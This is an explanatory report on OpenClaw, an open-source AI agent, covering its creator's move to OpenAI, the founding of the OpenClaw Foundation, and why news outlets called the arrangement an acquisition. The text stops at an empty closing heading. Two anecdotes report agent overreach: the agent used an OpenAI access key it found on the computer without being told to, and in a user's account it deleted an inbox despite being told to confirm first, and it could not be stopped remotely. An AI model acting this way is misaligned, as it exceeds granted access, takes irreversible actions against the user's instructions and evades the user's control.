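# OpenClaw's move to an independent foundation backed by OpenAI

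## OpenClaw and the announcement of February 2026

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that takes instructions through a chat app and carries them out on the user's computer by running commands, opening web pages or sending messages. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, and within three months it was among the most popular projects on GitHub, where many open-source developers keep their code. In February 2026, Steinberger joined OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that OpenClaw would move to a foundation, stay open source and keep OpenAI's support. The OpenClaw Foundation followed in July as a US nonprofit.

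The founders say that OpenAI hired a person and owns no part of the project, but several news outlets wrote that OpenAI had acquired OpenClaw. Choosing between these accounts requires knowing who owns the project, who makes its decisions, who pays for it, and whether it treats rival AI companies alike. Both accounts go back to two short texts that Steinberger and Altman published on the same weekend.

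### From a chat message to an action

Unlike a chatbot, which only answers in words, an agent such as OpenClaw can also act. Users install a long-running program, the Gateway, on a laptop, a home server or a rented machine. According to *Gateway architecture*, a page of OpenClaw's official documentation, this program handles all the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage. Phones and other computers can also connect to it and give it access to their camera, screen or location.

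Each incoming message starts a loop, and OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists its stages. The program first assembles the context, which consists of standing instructions, descriptions of the skills available to the agent, and the conversation so far. It sends this to a large language model, an AI system that produces text. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as one that runs a command. OpenClaw runs the command on the computer and passes the result back to the model, which may then return another request. When the model has finished, OpenClaw sends the reply to the chat and saves a record of the exchange.

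Steinberger's favorite example predates most of this machinery. He told it in an interview a few days before he announced his move, recorded in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*. His first prototype, which he built in an hour, passed WhatsApp messages to Claude Code, a coding agent made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and sent back the answers. He added image support and took the prototype on a trip to Marrakesh, where, in a hurry, he sent it a voice message asking about a restaurant. He had never built anything to handle voice, so he was surprised when the typing indicator appeared and an answer followed.

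He asked the agent how it had managed this. The message had arrived as a file with no extension, so the agent read the file's header, recognized an audio format called Opus, and converted the file with ffmpeg, a common media tool. It would next have used Whisper, a speech-recognition program, but Whisper was not installed. The agent instead found an access key for OpenAI's services on the computer, sent the audio to OpenAI for transcription, and answered the question from the transcript. These details come from the agent's own explanation, as Steinberger retold it, but they fit the loop described above, because a model that can run any command will sometimes put together a chain of commands that nobody planned.

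The same freedom can also cause harm. On February 23 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the story of a user who had told OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it delete the contents of an inbox. The user could not stop it by sending messages from a phone and had to run to the computer. Security researchers were already worried about the combination of three properties, which Mijares Torres (2026) listed in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*: OpenClaw has access to private data, can communicate with the outside world, and reads content from sources that its user has no reason to trust.

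### Why it runs on models from several companies

In Marrakesh, one company's model ran the conversation and another company's transcribed the voice. This was possible because OpenClaw has no model of its own. It supplies the chat connections, the tools, the memory and the agent loop, and relies on an outside model to generate responses. The OpenClaw documentation lists more than fifty services that users can connect, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, along with programs such as Ollama and LM Studio that run a model on the user's own hardware. Some of the entries cover only speech, images or search. The user picks a provider, logs in and names a default model, and can later switch providers without moving the Gateway or the files.

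Steinberger told Fridman that he had set up OpenClaw for a friend in Austria with an Anthropic subscription at about $100 a month, and the friend liked it enough to upgrade to the $200 plan. A few days later Anthropic blocked the friend because its rules did not allow that use of a subscription. The friend then signed up with the Chinese company MiniMax for $10 a month and kept using OpenClaw. Users can therefore choose a provider, but only if that provider allows the use.

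### A weekend project with several names

Steinberger, born in 1986, grew up in rural Austria and studied software engineering in Vienna. According to *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026), he then founded PSPDFKit, which sold other developers a toolkit for displaying PDF files in their apps, and spent 13 years on it. Running the company wore him out, and after he left, he could not write code at all for a while. He returned to programming in April 2025, when he discovered how much of the routine work AI could now do.

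OpenClaw began as WhatsApp Relay. ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the creation of the project's GitHub repository to November 24, 2025. In a February 15 post, Willison (2026) dates the first commit (a recorded change to the code) to November 25. Steinberger soon named his agent Clawd, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude, and the project became Clawdbot.

Anthropic objected to the project's name in January. According to Steinberger, an employee sent a friendly email, then a second one saying that the lawyers were getting uneasy. On January 27 he renamed the project Moltbot, a reference to lobsters molting their shells. He had the old and new account names open in separate browser windows, and crypto token promoters took the old name in the five seconds between two clicks, then used it to spread malware. He nearly deleted the whole project. Three days later he renamed it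 again, to OpenClaw. He wrote on the OpenClaw blog that trademark searches had come back clear this time and that he had bought the domains in advance. He had also called Altman to ask whether OpenAI objected to "Open" in the name.

The renamings did not slow the project down. On January 30 it had 117,532 stars, which GitHub users use to bookmark projects they like. By February 15 it had 196,000 stars and 10,000 commits from 600 contributors, by Willison's count. Starring a project takes one click, so stars measure attention better than use. The number of contributors can also overstate how widely the work was shared, since Fridman credited Steinberger alone with 6,600 commits in January and called him mostly a one-man team, and Steinberger agreed. At the end of that month he was only beginning to appoint other maintainers, who have the authority to accept changes into the code.

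This left one person with a very large project that, by his estimate, lost between 10,000 and 20,000 a month. He told Fridman that investors were pressing him to start a company but that he did not want to, because he had already done that and expected a conflict of interest. If an outside developer offered a feature that businesses would pay for, such as an audit log, he would be tempted to keep it out of the free version. The alternative was to join a big AI company, and by then he was talking to OpenAI and Meta. His condition for either was that the project stay open source. "Maybe it's gonna be a model like Chrome and Chromium," he added.

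That comparison is less reassuring than it may sound, because a project can have an open license and still follow one company's plans. Chromium is the open-source code on which Google builds its Chrome browser. Anyone can use it, and Microsoft and others have built browsers on it, but Google does much of the work and largely sets the direction. Steinberger also told Fridman that OpenClaw was too important to give to a company "and make it theirs". Neither of the February announcements mentions Chromium.

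### The two announcements

Steinberger published his announcement on his own website on Saturday, February 14. He began by writing that he was joining OpenAI "to work on bringing agents to everyone" and that "OpenClaw will move to a foundation and stay open and independent."

He writes that the month had been a whirlwind and that people kept asking him how they could invest. His next mission is to build an agent that "even my mum can use", which he says will require access to the newest models and research, and more thought about safety. He gives this as his reason for joining an AI company. He says OpenClaw could have become a huge company, but that prospect does not excite him, and he sees teaming up with OpenAI as the fastest way to reach everyone. He had spent the previous week in San Francisco with the major labs, and he thanks them.

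Steinberger writes that it had always mattered to him that OpenClaw "stays open source and given the freedom to flourish". The "strong commitments" he says OpenAI has made are only to enable him to dedicate his time to the OpenClaw community. He adds that OpenAI "already sponsors the project". Days earlier, he had described this help to Fridman as a little bit of tokens, meaning free use of OpenAI's models. He is still "working on making it a foundation", so no foundation existed on February 14. He says the project will remain a place for hackers and for people who want to own their data, "with the goal of supporting even more models and companies".

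Altman posted two paragraphs on X on Sunday, February 15, and Gruber (2026), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, reproduced both. In the first, Altman writes that Steinberger is joining OpenAI "to drive the next generation of personal agents" and calls him "a genius with a lot of amazing ideas" about how agents will work with one another. The paragraph ends with "We expect this will quickly become core to our product offerings." By "this" Altman probably means personal agents, which he hired Steinberger to build, because he has not yet mentioned OpenClaw.

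Altman introduces OpenClaw in the second paragraph of the announcement. He says it "will live in a foundation" and be open source, and that OpenAI will keep supporting it. He explains that he expects a future with a great many agents, and that it is important to OpenAI "to support open source as part of that".

Steinberger and Altman both promised a foundation, open-source code and continued support from OpenAI. Only Steinberger promised independence or mentioned other models and companies, though Altman did not contradict him on either point. OpenAI's side said only that weekend that the company would support an open-source project in a foundation, and it could keep that promise while running the foundation itself.

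Many later articles describe OpenClaw as "model-agnostic", meaning that users can choose to run it on models from different companies. The description is accurate, but it comes largely from the press and appears in neither post. Steinberger wrote of support for more models as a goal, and neither post commits OpenAI to it. The goal predates his job at OpenAI. Two weeks earlier, in the post that introduced the name OpenClaw and announced support for two Chinese models, he had listed "support for more models and providers" among his plans.

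### What neither post stated

Neither man mentioned a price for Steinberger's services or for anything belonging to the project, and neither said how much support OpenAI would provide or for how long. A few days later, Roytburg guessed at the salary, writing of "what's likely a six-figure-plus offer".

The posts also did not specify what kind of body the foundation would be. In the United States, "foundation" can mean a public charity, a fund with a single donor, or an association that companies join as paying members, and each has different rules about who may benefit. The July announcement on the OpenClaw blog described it as a 501(c)(3), a kind of nonprofit. In February, nobody outside could have known that, who would sit on the board, or who would choose its members. The posts gave no date and did not say who would hold the name OpenClaw, which was two weeks old at the time.

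The announcement left details open, and commentators interpreted it differently. Willison wrote in an update to his February 15 post that Steinberger planned to "transfer ownership" of OpenClaw to the foundation, though Steinberger had not used either word. The blogger Manton Reece, in *OpenClaw and OpenAI*, assumed the foundation would be independent and called the arrangement a great move. Nine days later, Gruber wrote sarcastically that he was sure OpenClaw would remain as open as the "open" in OpenAI's name.

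### Hiring, buying and owning

Much of the later argument comes from people using legal words loosely, so the differences are worth setting out once.

A company that hires a founder gets the founder's future work and, usually, the rights to what they create as part of the job. It does not get what the founder made earlier unless the employment contract transfers it. In an acquisition, a company buys another company, or assets such as code, patents or a brand, and then owns them. An acqui-hire falls between the two, with the main purpose of obtaining a company's people. Sometimes the buyer takes over the whole company and then drops its product, and sometimes it hires the team and leaves the company in place. Readers therefore can't tell from the term alone whether ownership of anything changed.

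OpenClaw had no obvious company behind it to buy. Steinberger said he could found one around the project but would rather not. A buyer would therefore have had to purchase assets, and an open-source project has fewer of these than one might expect.

Copyright in code initially belongs to whoever writes it, or to that person's employer if writing it is part of the job. By mid-February, some 600 people had contributed to OpenClaw, and each held the copyright in their own part unless they had signed it away. The copyright holders let others use the code under the MIT license, one of the shortest and most permissive licenses. Anyone may use the code, change it, sell it or build it into a closed product, provided the copyright notice stays in place.

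OpenAI therefore did not need to buy OpenClaw to use it, and others were already using it. Willison's post was mainly about AI.com, whose founder was advertising "the world's first easy-to-use and secure implementation of OpenClaw" at the time of the Super Bowl. The license allowed such a product, though Willison suspected that it did not exist.

The license also limits what a new owner could take away. Anyone who dislikes the direction of an open-source project can copy the code and start a separate project, called a fork. GitHub listed 16,578 forks by the end of January, but it counts every copy users make on the site, and many people make one only to propose a change. Steinberger told Fridman that moving to a license with limits on commercial use would be "very difficult with all the contributions". The difficulty may be more social than legal, since the MIT terms let anyone release new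 versions under stricter conditions if they keep the old notices. But the versions already published would stay free in practice, and annoyed contributors could continue developing those.

A fork can copy a project's code but not its name, because trademark law protects names and logos so that customers can tell whose product they are getting. Anthropic had no claim on Steinberger's code, but its rights in the name Claude were enough to make him rename Clawdbot. By his account, he also had to hand over the old web domains and could not forward visitors to the new address. When a project's code is free to all, its name is one of the few things a single party can keep to itself, along with the domains and the accounts used to distribute the software. It therefore mattered who would hold the OpenClaw name, which was still undecided in February.

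The foundation is a nonprofit, so unlike an ordinary company, it has no shareholders who own it, elect its board and can sell their stake or draw a profit. Even a large donor acquires no stake. Its tax status comes from section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which covers charities. It may pay staff a reasonable salary but may not pass its income to insiders, and if it closes, its remaining assets must go to another charitable or public purpose.

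A board runs the OpenClaw Foundation, which OpenAI does not legally own. OpenAI could still control the foundation if it appointed the directors, and it could gain influence less visibly by providing most of the money or employing the people on whom the work depends.

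## How the foundation was set up, and the founders' case that it is independent

Dave Morin, the foundation's first board member, says the idea of an OpenClaw foundation is older than Steinberger's job at OpenAI. Morin helped build the Facebook platform, which let outside developers run their apps inside Facebook, and now invests in young companies through his firm, Offline Ventures. He gave this account on March 2, two weeks after the announcements, to the investor and podcast host Jason Calacanis in This Week in Startups' *How the OpenClaw foundation bullet-proofed its future* (2026).

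### Morin's offer in January

Morin first heard of the software in late December 2025, in a group chat with friends from the early-2000s web industry. He tried it on the digital photo frames in his house, whose own software did not work, and 15 minutes later he had a web page for changing the pictures. Within a day he was sure it was something new, and he later compared it to the iPhone and Linux. In early January he contacted Steinberger to thank him.

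The project's Discord server had only hundreds of members then, and more than 100,000 by March. Morin told Steinberger he wanted to help protect the project whatever it became, and suggested they start working on a foundation "no matter what you decide". He had in mind a 501(c)(3) in which Steinberger would keep authority over technical decisions and as many of the big AI labs as possible would take part.

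If Morin remembers the order of events correctly, the foundation was not OpenAI's idea, and Steinberger did not need a deal with OpenAI to get one. But Morin was speaking after the deal, when this order suited him. Calacanis also said that as investors he and Morin had both been very disappointed that OpenClaw did not become a for-profit business, and that he was sure both had lobbied for one. That fits Morin's account less neatly, but Morin did not object and went on to talk about opportunities for investors. He may well have wanted both a foundation and a company, since an open-source project can have both, as Firefox does with Mozilla.

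### The condition Steinberger set

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Steinberger's condition was that the project stay open source, which was narrower than Morin's plan. Steinberger did not mention an OpenClaw foundation in that part of the conversation, although Morin says the two had been discussing one for about a month. He also said the deal was "not quite finalized yet". He may have added the foundation in the last days of negotiations, or he may have planned it all along and seen no reason to mention it. The February posts are consistent with both possibilities.

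He was in a good position to set conditions. He told both companies he was not doing this for the money, and told Fridman that if the job did not work out, "I can just do my own thing again." He expected people to say he had sold out, but he said the project would continue and, from what the companies had told him, might have more resources than before.

In the same conversation he said that he would not still be working on OpenClaw at 80. He had made it in three months alongside other projects and had more ideas, some of which needed a lab's newest models. A project that depends on one programmer who already expects to move on needs somebody else to look after it. This is an argument for a foundation, though he did not present it as one.

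### Four months of paperwork

By March 2 Morin's appointment to the board was public. Calacanis said it had calmed people who feared that OpenAI would shut the project down. "We're still working out all of the governance," Morin told This Week in Startups, though he expected Steinberger to keep making the decisions, especially the technical ones. The foundation did not have a donation page yet, but Morin hoped to have one within a couple of weeks. He said a 501(c)(3) is one of the most complicated kinds of organization to set up.

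Morin also explained why the project needed money. Anyone can propose a change to OpenClaw's code, known as a pull request, which a maintainer must accept or reject. Morin thought more than 5,000 of these were waiting at any given time, far more than the maintainers could get through. The maintainers were unpaid volunteers who had spent the previous weeks mostly on security. Morin wanted to pay the best of them once the foundation had the funds.

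OpenAI was already sponsoring the project, along with three companies that sell services to developers. Calacanis's co-host asked whether Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and Google's Gemini team might join them. Morin answered "let's hope so" and said he had conversations going with everyone.

Steinberger gave his first interview as an OpenAI employee later that month, at the company's headquarters. He said he "didn't even plan on working at any company" and insisted that OpenClaw would be a "little Switzerland" (Heath, 2026, *OpenClaw's creator on joining OpenAI and what's next*).

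Steinberger returned to the subject in April at AI Engineer Europe, a conference for programmers who build with AI. According to the written summary of his *State of the Claw* (2026), the project now had about 30,000 commits, three times as many as in mid-February, and nearly 2,000 contributors. It had also received 1,142 reports of security flaws, about 17 a day, and 99 of the reports were marked critical. Many appeared to come from AI agents, but a person still had to read each one, and few included a usable fix. Steinberger said that running the foundation was like running a company without a company's authority, because nobody can order volunteers to do anything, and he wanted full-time staff.

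He said the foundation was nearly complete, but the bank was delaying it. *OpenClaw Foundation*, a page of notes on the talk, records his complaint that the US banking system is "slow and very confused when you're not American". US banks have to identify the people who control an organization's account, and doing so for an Austrian founder without a US visa could plausibly have caused such a delay.

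In an undated Claw Times report, apparently from the same spring, Steinberger also said that the legal work needed only a few more weeks. He named Nvidia as a partner and said that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had already joined. Tencent was in the process of joining, and he was still talking to Microsoft. The forecasts about timing were all too optimistic. Morin had predicted a couple of weeks, but it took four months. During that time, Steinberger worked for OpenAI while the organization meant to keep the project independent was not yet running.

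### The launch on July 8

Morin and Steinberger announced the OpenClaw Foundation on the OpenClaw blog on July 8. They say its job is to provide governance and stable funding and to pay the people who keep the software running, while Steinberger "keeps making the calls". The foundation would keep OpenClaw under the MIT license.

The foundation started with ten full-time employees, the first in the project's history. Six are engineers: Vincent Koc, Josh Avant, Patrick Erichsen, Dallin Romney, Jason Sy and Gideon Adegbesan. Koc, the chief architect, had joined Steinberger early as a core maintainer, according to The New Stack's *OpenClaw at one* (2026). The other four handle operations: Jen Vescio runs partnerships, Matt Jasie finance, Hannes Rudolph community and Kelly Pike hiring. The founders say that they drew the team from OpenClaw's community, including its open-source maintainers, and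 that they were still recruiting. Morin had said in March that he wanted to pay the volunteers who did the work. The hires are a start, but most maintainers remained volunteers or worked for other companies.

Morin and Steinberger write that OpenClaw is "officially" a 501(c)(3), which suggests that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has approved an application. They do not say when. They also do not give the state or date of incorporation or the foundation's tax number, and a web search found none of these. Public records should contain them, because a US charity normally incorporates in one state and then applies to the IRS, which keeps a searchable list of approved organizations. The charity must also show its application and the IRS's reply to anyone who asks. Without those records, the evidence for the foundation's legal status is the founders' statement.

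The founders cite Linux, Apache and Mozilla as precedents, writing that these projects have lasted "because a neutral steward stands behind them". The three stewards are quite different. The Apache Software Foundation is a charity whose members are individuals. The Linux Foundation is a trade association whose largest corporate members hold board seats. The Mozilla Foundation is a charity that owns a company, which has long earned most of its income from Google, the maker of a competing browser. All three have kept important software open for decades, so they are a good precedent for survival, but they provide less evidence about how much influence a large backer can have.

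In their July post, Morin and Steinberger write that OpenAI has committed to keeping OpenClaw open and independent, and to supporting the foundation in that work. This goes further than anything said in February, when OpenAI promised only its support. A written commitment from OpenAI would be better evidence of independence than anything from the weekend of the announcements. But the founders only describe the commitment. They don't quote it, give its duration or explain what happens if OpenAI changes its mind.

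### Why not a company

The founders' case begins with Steinberger's decision not to start a second company. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that disagreements with his co-founders and high-pressure situations with customers at PSPDFKit, his previous company, had burned him out more than the hours had. A second company would also have taken him away from programming again.

It would also have brought the conflict of interest he feared over paid features. Some companies avoid this by giving everything away and trying to earn money in other ways, but he thought this was very difficult and getting harder. His example was Tailwind, a popular toolkit for designing web pages. Its maker had cut 75% of its employees because AI agents now did the design work and programmers no longer visited the website, where the company found its customers.

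He thought relying on donations was no better. "Yeah, good luck," he said. He was giving all the sponsorship money he received to the programmers whose free software OpenClaw is built on, and covering the project's losses himself.

The arrangement Steinberger ended up with avoids most of these problems, which may be the best thing about it. OpenAI pays his salary, and donors who get no share of any profit fund the foundation's staff, who maintain the software. OpenClaw itself doesn't have to earn anything, so nobody at the foundation has a financial reason to keep an audit log out of the free version. The arrangement also partly answers the suspicion that Steinberger sold out, because he had an obvious way to make as much money as possible from OpenClaw and declined it.

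### A platform that nobody can take away

Morin's main argument concerns the people who build on OpenClaw. He told This Week in Startups that having worked on several platforms, including Facebook's, he had seen "a lot of what can go right and what can go wrong". Calacanis described how a large company invites outside developers to build on its platform, everyone does well for a while, and then the company notices which of their products make the most money and decides to take those markets for itself. He mentioned Zynga, which made games for Facebook, and WordPerfect and WordStar, word processors that lost out to Microsoft's own on Windows. He thought Apple does the same thing more slowly and politely.

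A platform's owner can hurt a company that depends on it just by changing the platform's rules, as Facebook did with Zynga. Zynga's games spread because players could post about them to their friends, and Zynga collected payments from players directly. Facebook later restricted those posts and made games on its site accept payment in Facebook's own currency, keeping 30%. Zynga still owned its games, but it could do very little about either change because its customers were on Facebook.

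A developer who knows these stories will hesitate to build a business on software that OpenAI controls, because OpenAI also sells agents. The founders argue that OpenClaw belongs with an organization that doesn't sell agents and has no shareholders who would gain from taking over a developer's market. Morin said the foundation was meant to let entrepreneurs and investors expect the project to last, so that they can build on it and trust "that it's not going to be ripped out from under you".

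The MIT license already protects developers' access to the published code. But a business built on OpenClaw also needs somebody to fix security flaws, accept improvements and publish new versions. The license obliges nobody to do this work, but a foundation with paid staff can do it. With 17 reports of security flaws arriving every day, unmaintained code would soon be unsafe to run.

Even if OpenClaw stays open forever, OpenAI or Anthropic could still release something that makes a product built on it pointless, and a foundation can't do much about that. Morin said that every week, at his own firm's investment meetings, he hears from people who are terrified that the big AI models will replace their product within a year. He advised founders to work on coordinating several agents, or on collecting data that the models have not seen. He promised only that the OpenClaw software itself would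 remain available.

Morin has a stake in OpenClaw's independence because he invests in companies that work with AI agents, including Polsia, which uses agents to help people run small businesses. Such companies would benefit from a stable OpenClaw that no lab controls. His stake arguably strengthens his argument, since it gives him a reason of his own to object if OpenAI tried to take the project over.

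### Neutral ground

Both founders keep comparing OpenClaw to Switzerland, and they use the comparison for two different things.

In March, Morin based his case for independence on how the software works. Users can run OpenClaw on a Mac at home with AI models from many companies, and he thought the foundation "should play the same role in the ecosystem". By that reasoning, the organization behind software that lets users choose between companies should not belong to one of them.

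In a July post on the OpenClaw blog, he and Steinberger described a larger ambition, to create neutral ground where every lab can connect its models and work with the others on common standards. They say this work has begun in councils that the foundation has convened on how agents prove their identity, how they describe themselves, how to test them, and how businesses should deploy them. Such standards would matter if, as Altman wrote in February, people will soon use many agents that deal with one another. Agents from different companies would then have to recognize each other, and the companies are more likely to agree on how in a place that none of them owns.

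In *State of the Claw*, Steinberger said he had also deliberately spread the project's maintainers across several companies, so that the work would depend on fewer individuals and nobody would think OpenAI was in control. Claw Times quotes Steinberger, who works for OpenAI, as saying "I'm trying to minimize OpenAI's involvement."

The strategy makes sense even without assuming good intentions. Nvidia, Microsoft and Tencent have little reason to pay engineers to improve a competitor's property. If they came to believe that OpenAI owned OpenClaw, they could continue with a fork, and OpenAI would be left supporting a smaller project than the one that attracted it. On this view, OpenAI does better by leaving OpenClaw alone, so the founders don't have to rely on its generosity.

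### "OpenAI hired me, not OpenClaw"

When the foundation launched, Steinberger wrote on X, "OpenAI hired me, not OpenClaw." He added that the foundation is independent, "with sponsors rather than owners", and that it now has a full-time team. According to the notes in *OpenClaw Foundation*, one of the foundation's purposes was to keep the project's intellectual property and direction outside OpenAI, to prevent the narrative that the company had "bought OpenClaw".

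Thousands of programmers work for one company and contribute to an open-source project that belongs to somebody else, and few people would say the employer has acquired the project. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, led it for several years while working for a chip company called Transmeta, and Transmeta never owned Linux. Steinberger is better known than most such programmers, and OpenClaw is closer to his employer's business, but the founders would say that neither fact changes who owns OpenClaw.

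Morin similarly said that the foundation would secure OpenClaw's independence "regardless of where Peter works". If the founders are right, the foundation would keep its staff, its donors and the project even if Steinberger left for Meta next year. The same should hold if he stayed at OpenAI and lost interest in OpenClaw.

Steinberger evidently uses "sponsors rather than owners" to mean that companies can give money, computing or engineers without getting to run the project. That goes beyond the legal fact that no 501(c)(3) has owners. The founders also point to the number of supporters. They say the foundation works day to day with more than 30 organizations, and their July post includes OpenAI among several major donors.

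### What the case depends on

The argument so far has been about motives and structure, and much of it would be reasonable for any project in OpenClaw's position. Whether it describes this one depends on a number of facts:

- When OpenAI hired Steinberger, it did not also obtain the rights to OpenClaw's code, the name or the accounts through which users get the software. The foundation, or at least somebody other than OpenAI, holds them.
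- Steinberger makes decisions about OpenClaw as the person who started it, and OpenAI cannot give him orders about it. OpenAI does not choose the foundation's directors, and the project could carry on if he left either organization.
- OpenAI's money and services come without a right to direct the work. Other donors give enough that the foundation could survive if OpenAI stopped.
- OpenClaw treats models from Anthropic, Google and other competitors as well as it treats OpenAI's, and their makers can join the foundation's work on the same terms.

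## Why outlets wrote that OpenAI had acquired or owned OpenClaw

The claim that OpenAI had acquired or owned OpenClaw appeared within a day of Altman's post, almost five months before Steinberger wrote in July, "OpenAI hired me, not OpenClaw." Some who repeated the claim had misread the news, but others had noticed something that the word "hired" doesn't cover, and their version is harder to dismiss.

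### From "hires" to "bought it, sort of"

Bloomberg's story by Mijares Torres, which Fortune also ran on the evening of February 15, described the move as a hire. Two technology sites also used the verb "hire" in their headlines, Engadget's *OpenAI has hired the developer behind AI agent OpenClaw* and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI hires the developer behind OpenClaw* (2026), but both used stronger verbs in the text. VentureBeat (2026), which writes for corporate technology buyers, called the move an acquisition throughout its article, though it also reported the plan for an independent foundation.

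A week later, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) wrote in *OpenClaw Might Be a Security Nightmare for OpenAI* that Altman now had to make this kind of AI secure enough for businesses. On March 2, Calacanis was still unsure what to call the deal when he introduced Morin on This Week in Startups. He used the word "acquihired", then said he would get into "whatever the transaction was".

By June, the trade press was again calling Steinberger's move to OpenAI a hire. Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*, listed him alongside a marketing chief and a Google Cloud executive. Hall (2026), in *OpenClaw just launched an official app for iPhone, details here*, mentioned OpenAI only as a supporter.

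| Date (2026) | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| February 15 | Mijares Torres, Bloomberg | "OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer" |
| Mid-February | Engadget | "absorbed OpenClaw by hiring developer Peter Steinberger" |
| Mid-February | Tom's Guide | "(sort of) acquired OpenClaw by hiring developer Peter Steinberger" |
| Mid-February | VentureBeat | "the OpenClaw acquisition" |
| February 23 | Olson, Bloomberg Opinion | "now in the hands of OpenAI" |
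| March 2 | Calacanis, This Week in Startups | "our friend Sam Altman bought it, sort of" |
| June 10 | Haranas, CRN | "hiring the creator of OpenClaw" |
| June 29 | Hall, 9to5Mac | "gained OpenAI's support" |

Of these, only VentureBeat plainly claimed that OpenAI acquired OpenClaw, but it also wrote that Altman had "confirmed the hire". Engadget and Tom's Guide wrote that OpenAI took in the project by hiring the programmer, and neither reported a separate transaction. Olson's phrase could mean ownership, control or just responsibility for what happens next.

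Smaller sites were less careful. Michael Gu (2026) wrote in *OpenClaw Acquired by OpenAI* on February 16 that Altman had confirmed the acquisition. In his post, Altman had confirmed a hire and a foundation but did not mention buying anything. Geeky Gadgets also stated flatly that OpenAI "has acquired OpenClaw", then wrote that OpenAI hoped to benefit by hiring Steinberger.

### How the qualifications disappeared

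Headlines have little room for qualification. Leanware's *OpenAI Acquires OpenClaw* (2026) describes an arrangement in which Steinberger joins OpenAI through an acqui-hire, the project moves to an independent foundation, and OpenAI sponsors it. Anyone who saw only the title in search results would have come away with a claim that the article does not support.

Summaries can have the same effect. The published transcript of Calacanis's conversation with Morin includes an overview that appears to be machine-written. Calacanis hedges twice in one sentence of the conversation, but the overview states without hedging that the foundation protects OpenClaw "after its acquisition by OpenAI", and its entry for Altman calls him the chief executive "who acquired OpenClaw". Morin, the guest, spent part of the episode explaining why no company would control the project.

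An aggregator, a site that collects links to other people's posts, similarly listed Gruber's post of February 24 as "OpenAI Acquired OpenClaw". The post's text does not contain the word "acquired". It only quotes Altman and adds the sarcastic line about OpenAI's name. The page's address contains the words "open all the way down", which suggests that Gruber's own title was a joke about openness. However, a blogger can choose a page's address separately from its title, so Gruber may have written the aggregator's headline himself.

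In March, John Battelle's *How Long Will Your Claw Be Open?* (2026) linked to VentureBeat's article as the source for its claim that OpenAI had acquired OpenClaw. An older copy of the post, preserved in a search index, used the word "acquired" and described OpenClaw as "controlled by OpenAI". The current version, which Battelle last changed on March 24, reads "appeared to acquire" and adds "technically, its founder joined, but the narrative is clear".

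A search for corrections turned up only Battelle's, which is strange because he withdraws the factual claim but keeps the conclusion he drew from it. He keeps it because he was worried about what happens to open software once a large company takes an interest in it, and that doesn't require a formal purchase.

### Why it looked like a purchase

According to Gizmodo (2026), talk of a big technology company taking over OpenClaw, or of OpenClaw becoming a major company itself, had been "rampant" since the start of the year. Gizmodo correctly wrote that OpenAI had "acquired Steinberger", but a reader who already expected a takeover could easily take this to mean that OpenAI had acquired OpenClaw.

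The announcements did little to correct that expectation. Steinberger and Altman each announced the job and the foundation in one short post, so the two looked like parts of one deal. In a sense they were, because Steinberger had made the project's openness a condition of taking a job. Altman also said where OpenClaw "will live", which could suggest that OpenAI owned it, because chief executives do not usually announce plans for software their companies don't own.

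He also predicted that "this" would quickly become core to OpenAI's products. He probably meant personal agents, but a reader could take him to mean OpenClaw. That reading was more likely because the copies of the post embedded in articles by Gizmodo, Tom's Guide and Entrepreneur break off at "core to our…", before the paragraph about the foundation. All three articles mention elsewhere that OpenClaw would stay open, but someone who glanced at the embedded post would have seen a hire and a plan for OpenAI's products, and nothing about a foundation.

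Meta's interest also made the news sound like a takeover battle. Entrepreneur's *He Built a Viral AI Assistant As a Weekend Side Project* (2026) described a "fierce bidding war" and said that Steinberger had met xAI as well as Meta and OpenAI. Heath (2026), in *How did Meta lose the ClawFather?*, described it as recruitment. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, messaged Steinberger on WhatsApp, then asked for ten more minutes to finish some code, which impressed Steinberger. In Heath's account, Steinberger ended up with "two job offers". Companies do compete for employees, but "bidding" usually means offering a price for a thing, which here would most obviously be OpenClaw.

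OpenAI also discussed a bigger deal than the one it announced. The announcements named only Steinberger, but shortly before them The Information, a technology news site, reported in *OpenAI in Advanced Talks to Hire OpenClaw Founder, Others Connected to Agent Project* (2026) that the company wanted him and "a handful of other people" who helped maintain the software. It cited two people directly involved in the talks, who also said the two sides were discussing a foundation to run the existing project. If OpenAI had hired the whole group, it would have employed most of the people who knew the code well, and "acqui-hire" would have been a fair description.

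The report also shows that the foundation was part of the negotiations before anyone outside had criticized the deal, so neither OpenAI nor Steinberger made it up afterward to calm people down. It shows, too, that OpenAI took part in discussing what would happen to a project it did not own.

Reporters who covered AI had good reasons to suspect that a "hire" could amount to an acquisition. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders of the startup Inflection AI and most of its employees, and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. In July 2025 Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion to hire the chief executive of Windsurf, which makes coding tools, and license Windsurf's technology. Neither Microsoft nor Google acquired the company it dealt with, but each got much of what an acquisition would have given it. Companies were also making ordinary acquisitions.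 VentureBeat pointed out that Meta had recently bought Manus, which makes an AI agent, and Limitless, which makes a device that records its wearer's day.

Finally, the foundation did not exist yet. A reporter who asked in February who was in charge of OpenClaw could find only one person, who was about to start work at OpenAI. Some writers made the opposite mistake and treated the foundation as already established. Tom's Guide wrote that OpenClaw was "now an independent foundation", and Battelle wrote in March about its growth since becoming one, although Morin had said three weeks earlier that he was still working out the governance. Until July, an accurate article had to describe the project's independence as a plan, which made for a weak headline.

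### Where the "billions" came from

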